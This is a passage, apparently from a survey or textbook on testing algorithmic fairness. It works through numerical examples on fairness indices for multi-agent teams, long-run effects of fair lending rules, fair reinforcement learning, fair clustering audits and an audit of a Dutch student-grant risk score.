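Wang and Xie acknowledge under threats to validity that the index ignores the size of the rewards, so rewards of 3, 1 and 2 score the same as 6, 2 and 4, but they consider size a separate question from fairness. They also list the manually chosen thresholds and the small number of games and algorithms as threats, but don't discuss negative rewards. A tester could avoid most of these problems by also reporting the largest gap between agents' rewards and the lowest individual reward. Adding a constant to every total doesn't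 change the gap, and the lowest reward would reveal a team whose members all do badly.

A low reward may not mean unfair treatment. Wang and Xie mention that a predator may go around the prey to cut off its escape instead of chasing it directly. That predator may spend much of the episode far from the prey and earn less, even if its position makes the catch possible.

### Agents of unequal ability

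The three agents in the foraging game have levels of 1, 1 and 2, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Papoudakis and colleagues describe the standard version with individual rewards, in which the agents that collect an item split the reward in proportion to their levels. If all three collect everything together, they receive 25%, 25% and 50% of the total, which gives an index of 0.89. If the strongest agent also collects some food alone and ends up with two thirds of the total, while the others get a sixth each, the index is 0.67 and the episode is a failure.

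Whether this is unfair is debatable, because the strongest agent may have done more of the work. For cases where people have unequal claims, Jain and colleagues suggest dividing each share by what its recipient deserves before calculating the index. If an agent deserves reward in proportion to its level, the 25%, 25% and 50% split scores a perfect 1. The episode that failed now scores 0.89 and passes. Giving each agent exactly a third scores only 0.93, because the strongest agent gets less than it deserves. The tester still has to decide whether level is the right basis for a claim.

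Sharing work raises a similar problem. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, simulate hospital teams whose members have different skills. They penalise a team during training by

L = αG + (1 − α)M.

G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, applied to the number of tasks each agent does. M measures how badly the team matches tasks to skills:

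M = 1 − (total skill of the agents who did the tasks) / (total skill of the best agent for each task).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much equal workload counts compared with a good match.

Suppose one agent has a skill of 0.9 at chest compressions and 0.4 at rescue breaths, and another has the reverse. If each does one task, G is zero however they divide the tasks. M is 1 − 0.8/1.8, or 0.56, if each does the task it is worse at, and zero if they swap. Jain's index of their workloads would be 1 in both cases. Ekpo and colleagues say their results suggest that equal workload alone might lead to such mismatches. They use the formula to train teams, but a tester could also use it as an oracle.

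### Agents, people and protected groups

Jain's index doesn't change if two agents swap rewards, so it can't show whether the same kind of agent keeps losing. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* by treating some characteristics of agents as protected attributes. In their example, human-driven cars share the roads with AI-driven cars, and being driven by a person is the protected attribute. Demographic parity then requires agents with and without the attribute to have the same expected reward if they are alike in every other way.

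Suppose three human-driven cars earn 4 points each and three AI-driven cars earn 6. Jain's index is 0.96, well above any threshold in Wang and Xie's experiments, yet every human-driven car earns less than every AI-driven one. The index would be the same if the low rewards went to a random mixture of cars.

Unfair episodes can also balance out. If three agents take turns getting nothing while the other two earn 6 points each, every episode has an index of 0.67, but each agent earns 12 points over three episodes. FairTest could report thousands of failures like these without the policy disadvantaging any particular agent. To check whether it does, a tester would have to record which agent loses in each failure and compare the agents' average rewards over many undisturbed episodes.

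La Malfa and colleagues define their measures but don't test them. A follow-up, *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, 2025), uses them as penalties while training agents to collect resources in a game called Allelopathic Harvest. The penalties made the policies fairer but lowered reward, by similar amounts for agents with and without the protected attribute.

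Comparing robots that share work can be useful even without a protected attribute, because an idle robot wastes capacity and leaves its work to the others. If the agents represent people, such as drivers or nurses, an uneven division of rewards or tasks may also be unfair to those people.

Jain's index can't detect unfairness to people who aren't agents. Two hospital robots could share their deliveries equally and score a perfect 1 while both neglect the same ward, because the calculation doesn't include patients' waiting times. A lending policy is usually a single agent, with the borrowers as part of its environment. The index for a single agent is always 1, whatever happens to the borrowers.

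## Simulated lending: fairness of a policy over time

Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A lender's decisions this year therefore affect who qualifies next year. The usual group fairness measures miss this effect because they cover only one round of decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examined whether lending rules designed to be fair leave a disadvantaged group better off once its members have repaid or defaulted.

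In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. If ρ is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

The borrower's average change in score is zero when the repayment probability ρ is 2/3. At 0.6 the borrower loses 15 points on average, so a loan can harm even someone who will probably repay it. People whom the bank refuses keep their old scores. Liu and colleagues average the change over the whole group. They call the result active harm if the group's average score falls, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would under a bank that only maximizes profit.

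If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is 5ρ − 4, so it breaks even when ρ is 0.8. A bank that wants only profit lends to nobody below 0.8, so everyone it lends to can expect a higher score. It causes no active harm, but it refuses people between 2/3 and 0.8, who would have gained from a loan.

### How equal approval can lower a group's scores

Suppose 100 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to this bank. One unit of profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

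| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Expected profit per loan | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 240 | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 160 | −2.5 | −82.5 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank approves only the top row, which is 10% of A and 60% of B, and A's average score rises by 5.25 points. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. The most profitable common rate is 60%, because turning away good borrowers in B would cost the bank more than its bad loans to A. At that rate, the bank lends to 40 people in A who have a 50% chance of defaulting, and A's average score falls by 9 points.

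Equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, doesn't help here. The bank would approve the same 60 people in A and reduce its approvals in B to 220.

The harm depends on A being the smaller group. If B also had 100 members, in the same proportions, the bank's best common rate would be no higher than 20%, and A's average would rise by 5 to 6 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if a profit-seeking bank would lend to B at a rate that would lower A's scores, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough share of the population.

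They also show that neither fairness rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equality of opportunity can reduce lending to A if the profit-seeking bank already approves a larger share of A's good borrowers than of B's.

### Two banks and 301,536 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten, because a more cautious bank makes fewer risky loans under any rule. Neither profit-seeking lending nor equality of opportunity caused active harm at either ratio, and at a ratio of four they had similar effects on the Black group's scores.

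The data record who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They don't include how any loan changed anyone's score, so the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions. The rule that a refusal does no harm is also an assumption, although Liu and colleagues note that being turned down can lower a real credit score slightly.

The bank may also systematically underestimate one group's scores. It then lends that group too little, so a rule that increases lending to the group is more likely to help. In the example above, if the 40 people rated at 0.5 would repay 80% of the time, demographic parity would raise A's average by 18 points instead of lowering it by 9.

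Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve the top 20 people in A. That would raise A's average score by 6 points and cost the bank 5 of its 125 units of profit, compared with 65 under demographic parity. But this works only if the bank can predict how a loan will change people's scores.

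### From one round to a hundred

D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds and released the simulation software as ML-fairness-gym (Srinivasan, 2020). At each step, the bank sees an applicant's credit score and group and decides whether to lend. The simulation then draws repayment or default at random and adjusts the score, which affects later applications from members of that group.

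The researchers compared a bank that maximises profit with one that also has to satisfy equality of opportunity. They tracked the bank's cash, the share of good borrowers it approved, the total number of loans to each group, and each group's average chance of repaying.

The bank with the fairness rule lent more to the group that started with lower scores, and that group's scores fell further behind than under the profit-seeking bank. In Liu and colleagues' one-round test on real scores, the two policies had similar results for the Black group. The longer run may not be the only reason for the difference, since the simulations may also differ in other settings.

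Whether the group was worse off depends on the measure. It had lower credit scores, but it also received significantly more loans, and Srinivasan accepts that one could argue either way. A loan that ends in default may still have paid for a car or a course. If a tester records only credit scores, or only loans, that choice partly determines the conclusion.

The bank equalised approval rates between groups at every step, counting only people who would have repaid, yet the same rates were unequal over the whole simulation. The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers of such people.

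| Period | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 68 of 120 (57%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

This is Simpson's paradox. Most of group 1 applied in the year the bank was strict, and most of group 2 applied in the year it was generous. The bank would therefore pass an audit of each year separately but fail one that pooled both years.

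The software can also simulate other decisions. The slides *ML fairness gym* (Listik, 2020) describe a setting where college applicants can pay to raise their scores. In another setting, someone with too few inspectors to cover every site has to decide where to look for harmful incidents.

### When a fairer policy also helps the lender

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a version of the same lending model to look for a case in which a fairer policy turns out better for the lender as well. The results above could suggest instead that fairness rules tend to backfire in the long run.

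Their lender chooses among policies that minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. On past data, a higher λ always costs the lender something. Valdrighi and colleagues then let each policy change the applicants' scores and apply it again to the population it has produced.

They prove that, under certain conditions, every weight below some positive value is a poor choice, because a larger weight would leave the lender and the disadvantaged group at least as well off, and at least one of them better off. Lending to an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point costs nothing on average, and an applicant who repays comes back with a higher score as a more profitable customer. A lender that counts only its gains and losses on the loans it makes therefore benefits from lending slightly below its break-even point, provided that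 repayment makes people more likely to repay again.

The result is simplest if unfairness means the harm that refusals cause the worse-off group, because reducing that harm never requires the lender to refuse more people. If unfairness means the gap between the groups, the lender can also narrow it by refusing more people in the better-off group. The result then requires the lender to gain more from one group than it loses from the other.

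A benefit to the lender doesn't prove that borrowers benefit. Suppose the lender's loss is its share of wrong decisions, and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. Repaying leaves this chance unchanged, while defaulting lowers it to 20%. If the lender refuses the applicant now, its next decision about them will still have a 50% chance of being wrong. If it lends, there is a 50% chance that the applicant defaults, and refusing them next time would then have only a 20% chance of being wrong. Lending therefore lowers the lender's expected error next time from 50% to 35%, although it doesn't improve the applicant's prospects.

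On the 2003 credit data, Valdrighi and colleagues confirmed that small fairness weights were poor choices for a lender that counts only the loans it makes. But the smallest weight worth choosing was higher when they assumed a larger gain from repayment relative to the loss from default. To use this result, a lender would need to know how its own loans change people's scores.

### Judging an action by its long-run value

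Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, build the future into the definition of fairness. They use Q*(s, a), the total reward a decision-maker can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. A learning algorithm is fair if, in every state and at every step,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) implies P(a) ≥ P(a′),

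where P is the probability that the algorithm chooses the action. It must therefore never favour a worse action over a better one. Jabbari and colleagues use long-run value because immediate reward would rule out useful sacrifices. A firm that recruits from unfamiliar backgrounds may lose some productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool of applicants.

The rule has to hold, with high probability, while the algorithm is still learning, because the people it rejects during that time are real applicants. Until the algorithm has enough data to determine which actions are better, it has to give each one an equal chance of being chosen, which can make learning extremely slow.

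To prove this, Jabbari and colleagues use a row of n states. One action moves the learner a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 0.5 or 1. Until the learner has observed that last reward, it has no evidence of whether moving right is better, so the fairness rule makes it choose between the two actions with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 moves to the right in a row to reach the last one, which takes about a million steps on average. A learner without the fairness rule could get there in 19 steps. With k actions, the number of steps grows like kⁿ.

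Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm, Fair-E³, whose learning time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states. It meets a weaker standard of fairness, which forbids favouring an action only if its long-run value is worse by more than a set amount α. Allowing the algorithm to favour a worse action by a small margin of probability doesn't solve the problem. Fair-E³'s learning time still contains the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), and they prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable. With two actions (k = 2), the factor is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99, so learning fairly takes far longer as the learner looks further ahead.

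The definition has a more basic limitation as a test oracle, because it is based on value to the decision-maker. Any policy that maximises long-run reward passes the weaker version. If the reward is a bank's profit, the most profitable policy passes regardless of how it affects borrowers' scores. Jabbari and colleagues call their definition "weakly meritocratic" and treat it as a minimum. It allows an algorithm to prefer group A when A is the better choice, but to choose between the groups with equal probability when B is better.

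### FAReL: keeping a record of every decision

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) measure a policy's reward and its treatment of people separately. They argue that a higher fraud rate among transactions from one continent may not justify checking that continent's customers more often, even if doing so catches more fraud.

FAReL stores the history of a policy's decisions. Each entry contains the state, the action, the reward and any feedback on whether the action was correct. It then calculates fairness over a chosen stretch of this history. For demographic parity in hiring, the score is

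F = −|share of group g hired − share of group h hired|.

If a firm hires 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women over the chosen period, F is −0.20, where zero means exact fairness. The history also records when each fact was true, because a person may be older when they reapply, or may make a payment while travelling on another continent.

Cimpean and colleagues used FAReL to train policies in two simulations based on real data distributions. In one, the policy hires people for a team and tries to treat applicants equally, and in the other it looks for fraudulent card payments and tries to spread the burden of checks fairly. They report that FAReL learned fairer policies with only a minor loss of reward. Group fairness and individual fairness didn't necessarily occur together, as Galhotra and colleagues had already found for classifiers. FAReL learns several policies with different trade-offs between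 fairness and performance, so the people responsible can choose among them instead of fixing the balance beforehand.

Feedback is a harder problem outside a simulator. A bank confirms fraud mainly in the payments it checks, just as an employer can't assess the applicants it rejected. Suppose the bank flags 40 payments from each of two continents and finds 30 frauds in each set. Its records look the same for both, but if it missed 10 frauds from the first continent and 60 from the second, it caught 75% of the fraud in the first and 33% in the second. Cimpean and colleagues mention random checks and customers' reports as ways to find the missed cases.

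### Choosing a horizon

A test of long-run fairness needs a time horizon. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys definitions that cover anything from one step to many. Liu and colleagues chose one step because designers usually know when they will review and perhaps replace a system, and because the state of the economy may matter more than the lending rule over longer periods.

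The choice of time horizon can reverse a result. Suppose a new rule lowers a group's average score by 9 points in its first year and raises it by 4 in each later year. The average is down 5 points after two years but up 3 after four. A discount factor also sets a horizon, though less visibly. If γ is 0.9 per year, a benefit ten years away counts for 35% of its size, and if γ is 0.99, it counts for 90%. Testers should choose the horizon before seeing the results, preferably to match the date of the next review, and publish the figures for every period up to that horizon.

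### Using a lender's records instead

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways to estimate the effects of a new policy. A tester who knows how people respond to decisions can run a simulation. Otherwise, the tester can use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's effects from records collected under a different policy.

A common method gives each recorded history i a weight:

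estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = product of π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all steps.

G is the outcome that matters, such as the change in a borrower's score. The old policy b chose action a in state s with probability b(a | s), and the new policy π would choose it with probability π(a | s). Histories that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one get more weight.

Suppose the old lender approved 20% of applicants in a certain score range, at random, and the new one would approve 80%. Each approval multiplies a borrower's weight by four, and each refusal divides it by four. After five decisions, a borrower approved every time has a weight of 1,024. Only one borrower in 3,125 would have that history under the old policy, compared with about a third under the new one. A few records would therefore determine much of the result, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the horizon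 gets longer.

The method fails completely if the old lender never did what the new one would do. A bank with a strict cut-off has no records of loans to people below it, who are the people a fairness rule would newly approve. The bank could approve a few of them at random to collect this data, but such experiments raise ethical problems when the decision is serious. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by tossing a coin.

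Outsiders also know little about how lenders test their models. American financial institutions have run algorithmic fairness programmes for decades, yet Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe *The Fair Lending Model* as the first empirical account of how these institutions test for and reduce discrimination.

### People who stop applying

Both methods need a rule for people who leave the data. If half of a group's applicants have a score of 600 and half have 500, the average is 550. If those with 500 stop applying after repeated refusals, the average among the remaining applicants rises to 600, although nobody's score has improved.

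In the simulation in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, loan applicants are linked in a social network and can opt out depending on how fairly they think the bank treats them. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity narrowed the immediate gap in retention between groups but didn't guarantee fairness over time. A model based on causal fairness kept the groups more balanced and had lower long-term unfairness.

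A simulator can keep following people after they leave. With real records, the tester can instead fix the group at the start, keep everyone in the denominator and report departures separately. The tester can also calculate the result twice, once assuming the leavers' scores stayed the same and once assuming they fell.

### What simulation can settle

Unlike waiting for real results, simulation lets the tester run two policies on the same starting population, and no one loses a home or a job if one of them turns out badly. Simulation also avoids two weaknesses of an ordinary test set that Srinivasan points out. Such a set may leave out people who never got a loan, and it can't show how today's decisions change tomorrow's applicants.

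The main weakness is that the result depends on how the tester assumes people respond. In the example with 100 people in group A, demographic parity lowered the group's average score by 9 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, with everything else unchanged, the same 60 loans would raise the average by 9 points.

Getting these assumptions right is difficult. Raab and Liu (a different Liu) say that realistically modelling how gaps between groups develop is an open problem. They want models in which such gaps come from unequal starting conditions, not from assumed inherent differences between groups. VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions* reports that the ML-fairness-gym team also warns that its simulations aren't meant to be highly realistic and that the best policy in a simulation may not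 be the best in practice.

A tester can still learn from the simulation by varying the assumptions to find where the answer changes. In the example, demographic parity lowers group A's average score only if a default lowers a borrower's score by more than 112.5 points. A bank that knows its customers typically lose about 60 points, or about 200, can use this result without knowing the exact figure. If the bank can only estimate that the loss is between 90 and 130 points, it needs better data on how far scores fall after a default before it can tell whether the rule would help or harm.

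## Clustering: testing a grouping that has no correct answer

A company that sorts its customers into clusters has no correct grouping to check the clusters against, whereas a lender can check its predictions against repayments. A tester can only look at who is in each cluster, how well the cluster fits them, and how the company uses the clusters.

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, describe k-means as perhaps the most widely used clustering method. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm works as follows:

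1. Place k centres at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

Suppose a card company wants to sort eight customers into two clusters. They make 6, 9, 11, 14, 26, 29, 31 and 34 purchases a month. If the centres start at 6 and 14, only the customers with 6 and 9 purchases join the first cluster. The centres move to 7.5 and about 24, so the customers with 11 and 14 purchases switch to the first cluster. The centres then move to 10 and 30, and nobody switches again. The company might design one offer for people who make 10 purchases a month and another for people who make 30.

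The algorithm searches for the grouping with the smallest average squared distance between people and their centres. It can stop before it finds that grouping, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters. A fairness test should therefore cover several runs, unless the company has already settled on its clusters.

Equalized odds and other measures based on errors don't work for clustering because there are no correct answers to compare the results with. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair Clustering* that two algorithms can produce very different clusters from the same data, with no ground truth to show which is right.

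### Balance

Demographic parity needs no correct answers, so researchers could adapt it to clusters. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, a paper they first presented in 2017, define the balance of a cluster with r members of one group and b of the other as

balance = min(r/b, b/r).

A cluster with 3 members of one group and 6 of the other has a balance of 0.5. An even split gives 1, and a cluster with only one group gives 0. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster. Chierichetti and colleagues based the measure on disparate impact, the American legal doctrine that a decision can be discriminatory if it affects groups very differently, even when it doesn't use the protected attribute.

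No clustering can be more balanced than the population it divides, so a balance of 0.5 is the best possible score for 300 men and 600 women. When there are more than two groups, researchers usually set a minimum and maximum for each group's share of every cluster. For a group that makes up half the population, these might be 40% and 60%.

Small clusters can also be unbalanced by chance. If a company picked nine people at random from a population with two equally large groups, the split would be 6 to 3 or more uneven 51% of the time. The chance that ten such clusters would all have a balance above 0.5 is less than one in 1,000. A tester should therefore compare the observed balance with the balance of random clusters of the same sizes.

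### Social fairness

Balance depends only on who is in each cluster, not on how well the centre represents them. If the company designs an offer for the typical member, the offer suits a customer far from the centre less well. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) therefore proposes that the centres should represent different groups equally well.

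Ghadiri and colleagues call a similar requirement social fairness. For each group g, they calculate

cost of g = (1/n) Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²,

where n is the size of the group, x is one member's data and c(x) is the centre of that member's cluster. No group's average should be much higher than another's. The table shows two companies with two clusters each. The numbers are the monthly purchases of customers from groups A and B, and the first company is the one described above.

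| Company | Cluster with centre 10 | Cluster with centre 30 | Balance | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 9, 11; B: 6, 14 | A: 29, 31; B: 26, 34 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Second | A: 8, 9, 11, 12 | B: 28, 29, 31, 32 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first company's clusters are perfectly balanced, but its offers fit group A much better than group B. The second company's offers fit both groups equally well, but no cluster contains members of both groups. If the second offer carries a higher interest rate, everyone in B pays it and nobody in A does, yet the clustering still passes the social fairness test.

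Ghadiri and colleagues ran ordinary k-means on census records and found that the average squared distance to the assigned cluster center was up to 15% higher for women than for men, and up to four times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for white people. Part of that gap may come from how they prepared the data. They rescaled every column to the same variance, which gives rare characteristics a lot of weight. If one person in 500 comes from a certain country and the country has its own yes-or-no column, that column alone adds 499 to that person's squared distance from the average.

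The Fair-Lloyd algorithm changes only the third step of k-means. It places the centres between the two groups' averages in each cluster, at the points that make the higher of the two groups' costs as low as possible. On three datasets, it made the two groups' costs equal or nearly equal and raised the population's average cost by at most 4.1%.

A large gap doesn't prove that a fairer clustering exists. In the first company's clusters, A and B have the same averages, 10 and 30, but B's customers are more spread out, so no other pair of centres would bring B's cost below 16. The clustering is therefore the best available for the worse-off group, although the costs are very unequal. A tester who finds a gap can run Fair-Lloyd to see how much of it is avoidable.

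### Auditing a finished grouping

A tester has to choose the protected groups before measuring balance or social fairness. Davidson and Ravi (2022), in *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness*, instead check whether any combination of protected attributes is scarce in one cluster and common in the others. Their test needs only the finished clusters and the members' attributes, so it works even if people made the clusters by hand.

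Combinations of attributes matter because a grouping can be fair on average to women and to married people but still exclude married women. With m yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations.

The test takes each cluster in turn as the target. It looks for a set of attributes such that

- at most a share α of the target's members have at least one of the attributes, and
- at least a share β of the members of every other cluster do.

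The tester chooses α and β. If the set is "female" and "low income", the test counts everyone who is a woman, has a low income, or both. When these people are scarce in the target, men with higher incomes must be over-represented there, so the search also covers groups defined by several attributes at once. An optimisation program finds the smallest set that meets both conditions. The tester can then exclude that set and search again. An expert decides whether each result is acceptable.

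The second condition can hide serious cases. Suppose there are six equally large clusters, and a group makes up 40% of four of them but is absent from the other two. If one of those two is the target, one of Davidson and Ravi's formulas pools the remaining five clusters and compares the group's 32% share there with its zero share in the target. But their program requires every other cluster to reach β, so it doesn't report the problem, because the group is also absent from one of the other five.

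Davidson and Ravi prove that the search is NP-complete, even with two clusters. This means no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly as the number of attributes grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof shows that a fast method would also solve the set cover problem, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

In practice, there are often few enough attributes for a computer to try every set. Thirteen attributes give only 8,191 sets, though 40 give about a trillion. Davidson and Ravi also conclude that nobody can efficiently adjust an unfair grouping to pass the test. The proof doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it concerns the hardest cases of finding unfairness and doesn't rule out simple repairs in ordinary cases.

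Other audits of finished clusters are easier. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) uses no protected attributes and tests whether enough people to fill an average-sized cluster would all be closer to some other centre. With 900 people and nine clusters, that means 100 people. For each possible new centre, the auditor divides each person's distance to their current centre by their distance to the new one and takes the 100th largest result. If that is 2, 100 people would all be at least twice as close to the new centre. The auditor reports the largest of these figures across all possible centres, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of people times the number of possible centres. For clusters without centres, there are too many possible groups to check them all, so *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (2024) gives a method that estimates a related violation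 to within a known factor.

### Fair by one attribute, unfair by others

Davidson and Ravi applied their test to census records that an existing algorithm had sorted into six clusters while balancing one attribute. They then searched for unfairness in the other three attributes, which can form seven combinations, counting each attribute alone.

| Attribute that the algorithm balanced | Unfair combinations of the other three |
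|---|---|
| Gender | 5 |
| Education | 3 |
| Marital status | 5 |
| Occupation | 3 |

A clustering that is fair by gender may therefore be unfair by education or occupation. The experiment doesn't show whether balancing one attribute made the balance of the others worse, because Davidson and Ravi don't report the same counts for ordinary clustering.

A second version of the test takes into account that some clusters lead to better treatment than others. Davidson and Ravi illustrate it with 32 people, eight of whom belong to a certain group. One cluster has 24 people, six of them from the group, and the other has eight, two of them from the group. The group makes up a quarter of each cluster, so the first version detects no unfairness. If membership is worth 1 point in the large cluster and 4 in the small one, the group gets 6 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 14 points. If each of its members had an equal chance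 of joining either cluster, the group's expected total would be 8 × (1 + 4)/2 = 20, so the second version indicates possible unfairness.

This is a false alarm. The small cluster has only eight places, so not everyone can have an equal chance of joining either cluster. The other 24 people get 18 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 42 points, or 1.75 each, the same as the group's members. A random allocation that kept the cluster sizes would also give the group 14 points on average. Weighting the clusters is still useful when a group is slightly under-represented in several of the best ones, because differences that are each too small to report can add up.

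Davidson and Ravi applied the weighted version to California's 53 congressional districts, using 13 characteristics from the 2010 census and each district's property tax base per person as the benefit. The problem with sizes matters little here because the districts have similar populations. They collected 100 examples of groups with at least 20% less of the benefit than a random allocation would give them. Most involved race, and the examples were concentrated in six districts, including ones in Oakland, Fresno and Los Angeles. But the result reflects where people live more than how officials drew the districts, and redrawing them wouldn't give anyone a better-funded school because congressional boundaries don't decide where local taxes go.

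### One narrow idea of justice

Deepak P (2020), in *Whither Fair Clustering?*, argues that research on fair clustering has relied on one narrow idea of justice. Balance fits the view that characteristics people are born with, such as sex or race, shouldn't affect what they get. Other views give more weight to need or to what people deserve. For example, an applicant from a poor region who learned a trade despite having few facilities may deserve special credit, which balanced clustering doesn't give.

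Balancing the clusters also makes them fit the data less closely, and Deepak P complains that researchers measure how much fit is lost without asking which people are affected. An algorithm usually restores balance by moving people at the edge of a cluster, because they are nearly as close to another centre. If most applicants have either no career break or a long one, those with a medium-length break are the most likely to be moved, which may help or harm them.

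Increasing balance can leave every group worse off. Dickerson and colleagues discuss the example of assigning pupils to schools. Suppose groups A and B live in separate neighbourhoods of the same size, 10 kilometres apart, each with its own school. If all pupils attend the nearest school, the balance is zero. To raise it to 1, half the pupils in each neighbourhood must travel 10 kilometres. Mixed schools may be worth some travel, but if the distance is large enough, both groups end up worse off, and balance alone can't show what that distance is.

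Deepak P's main example is a job that attracts too many applications for the employer to read them all. The employer sorts them into hundreds of clusters, reads one typical application from each, and applies its decision on that one to the whole cluster. Some clusters may need a closer look first, but each applicant ends up shortlisted or rejected. The mix of people that matters is then the one on the shortlist, so requiring balance in every cluster is, in his words, "a needlessly constrained problem".

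### Checking what each cluster leads to

Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Labeled Clustering*, apply the fairness requirement to outcomes instead of clusters. All the clusters with the same outcome, such as "hire" or "reject", count as one group of people. Suppose an employer has four clusters of 100 applicants:

| Cluster | Women | Men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | shortlist |
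| 2 | 20 | 80 | shortlist |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | reject |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | reject |

The balance is only 0.25, but the shortlist contains 100 women and 100 men. If the employer shortlisted cluster 3 instead of cluster 2, the balance would still be 0.25, but the shortlist would contain 150 women and 50 men. The balance stays the same because it doesn't depend on which clusters are shortlisted. Perfect balance makes the outcomes proportional, because every cluster then has the same mix as the whole population, but outcomes can also be proportional without it.

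Meeting the looser requirement also worsens the clustering less. Esmaeili and colleagues sorted census records into clusters and supposed that an advertiser would show an expensive product to the clusters with high capital gains. They then reassigned some people to other centres so that each racial group's share of the people receiving each outcome was within 10% of its share of the population. This increased the total distance to the centres by as little as 0.59%, while an algorithm that applied the same limit to every cluster increased it by up to 70%. The advantage was smaller on credit card records.

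If the centres are fixed and each already has one of a small number of outcomes, the best reassignment is also quick to compute. The method took less than 90 seconds for 500,000 people, while the algorithm that works on every cluster took about 30 minutes. The problem becomes NP-hard if the user must also choose which centre gets which outcome under the full set of constraints, as when a city decides where to put its better-equipped clinics.

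Reassigning people can create a different kind of unfairness. Correcting the proportions may move an applicant from the nearest cluster, which leads to rejection, to a shortlisted one, while a similar applicant from another group stays where they are. Equal shares also ignore qualifications, as the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits does. The two measures are alike because clustering works as a classifier once each cluster leads to a decision. A tester can then use any classifier measure that doesn't need ground truth.

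### The Dutch student grant: clustering as a testing tool

All the group fairness tests above require knowing which group each person belongs to, but many organisations don't record this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) said it was still unclear how the two laws interact.

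Holstege and colleagues used clustering to look for bias without this information. They examined a risk score that the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used from 2012 to 2023 to help decide which students to investigate. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who only claimed to have moved out. A simple formula produced the score, based mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. For example, a student aged 21 or 22 who lived two to five kilometres from their parents normally got a score of 78 if they were in the lowest level of vocational education and 52 if they were at university. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

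The score didn't use ethnicity or country of birth, but it contributed to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. A 2023 audit had already examined the problem using demographic figures, so Holstege and colleagues could check whether clustering would have pointed to the same students.

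Their main dataset covers 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014. They left out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for example because the parents' address was missing. The clustering method then worked as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most from student to student.
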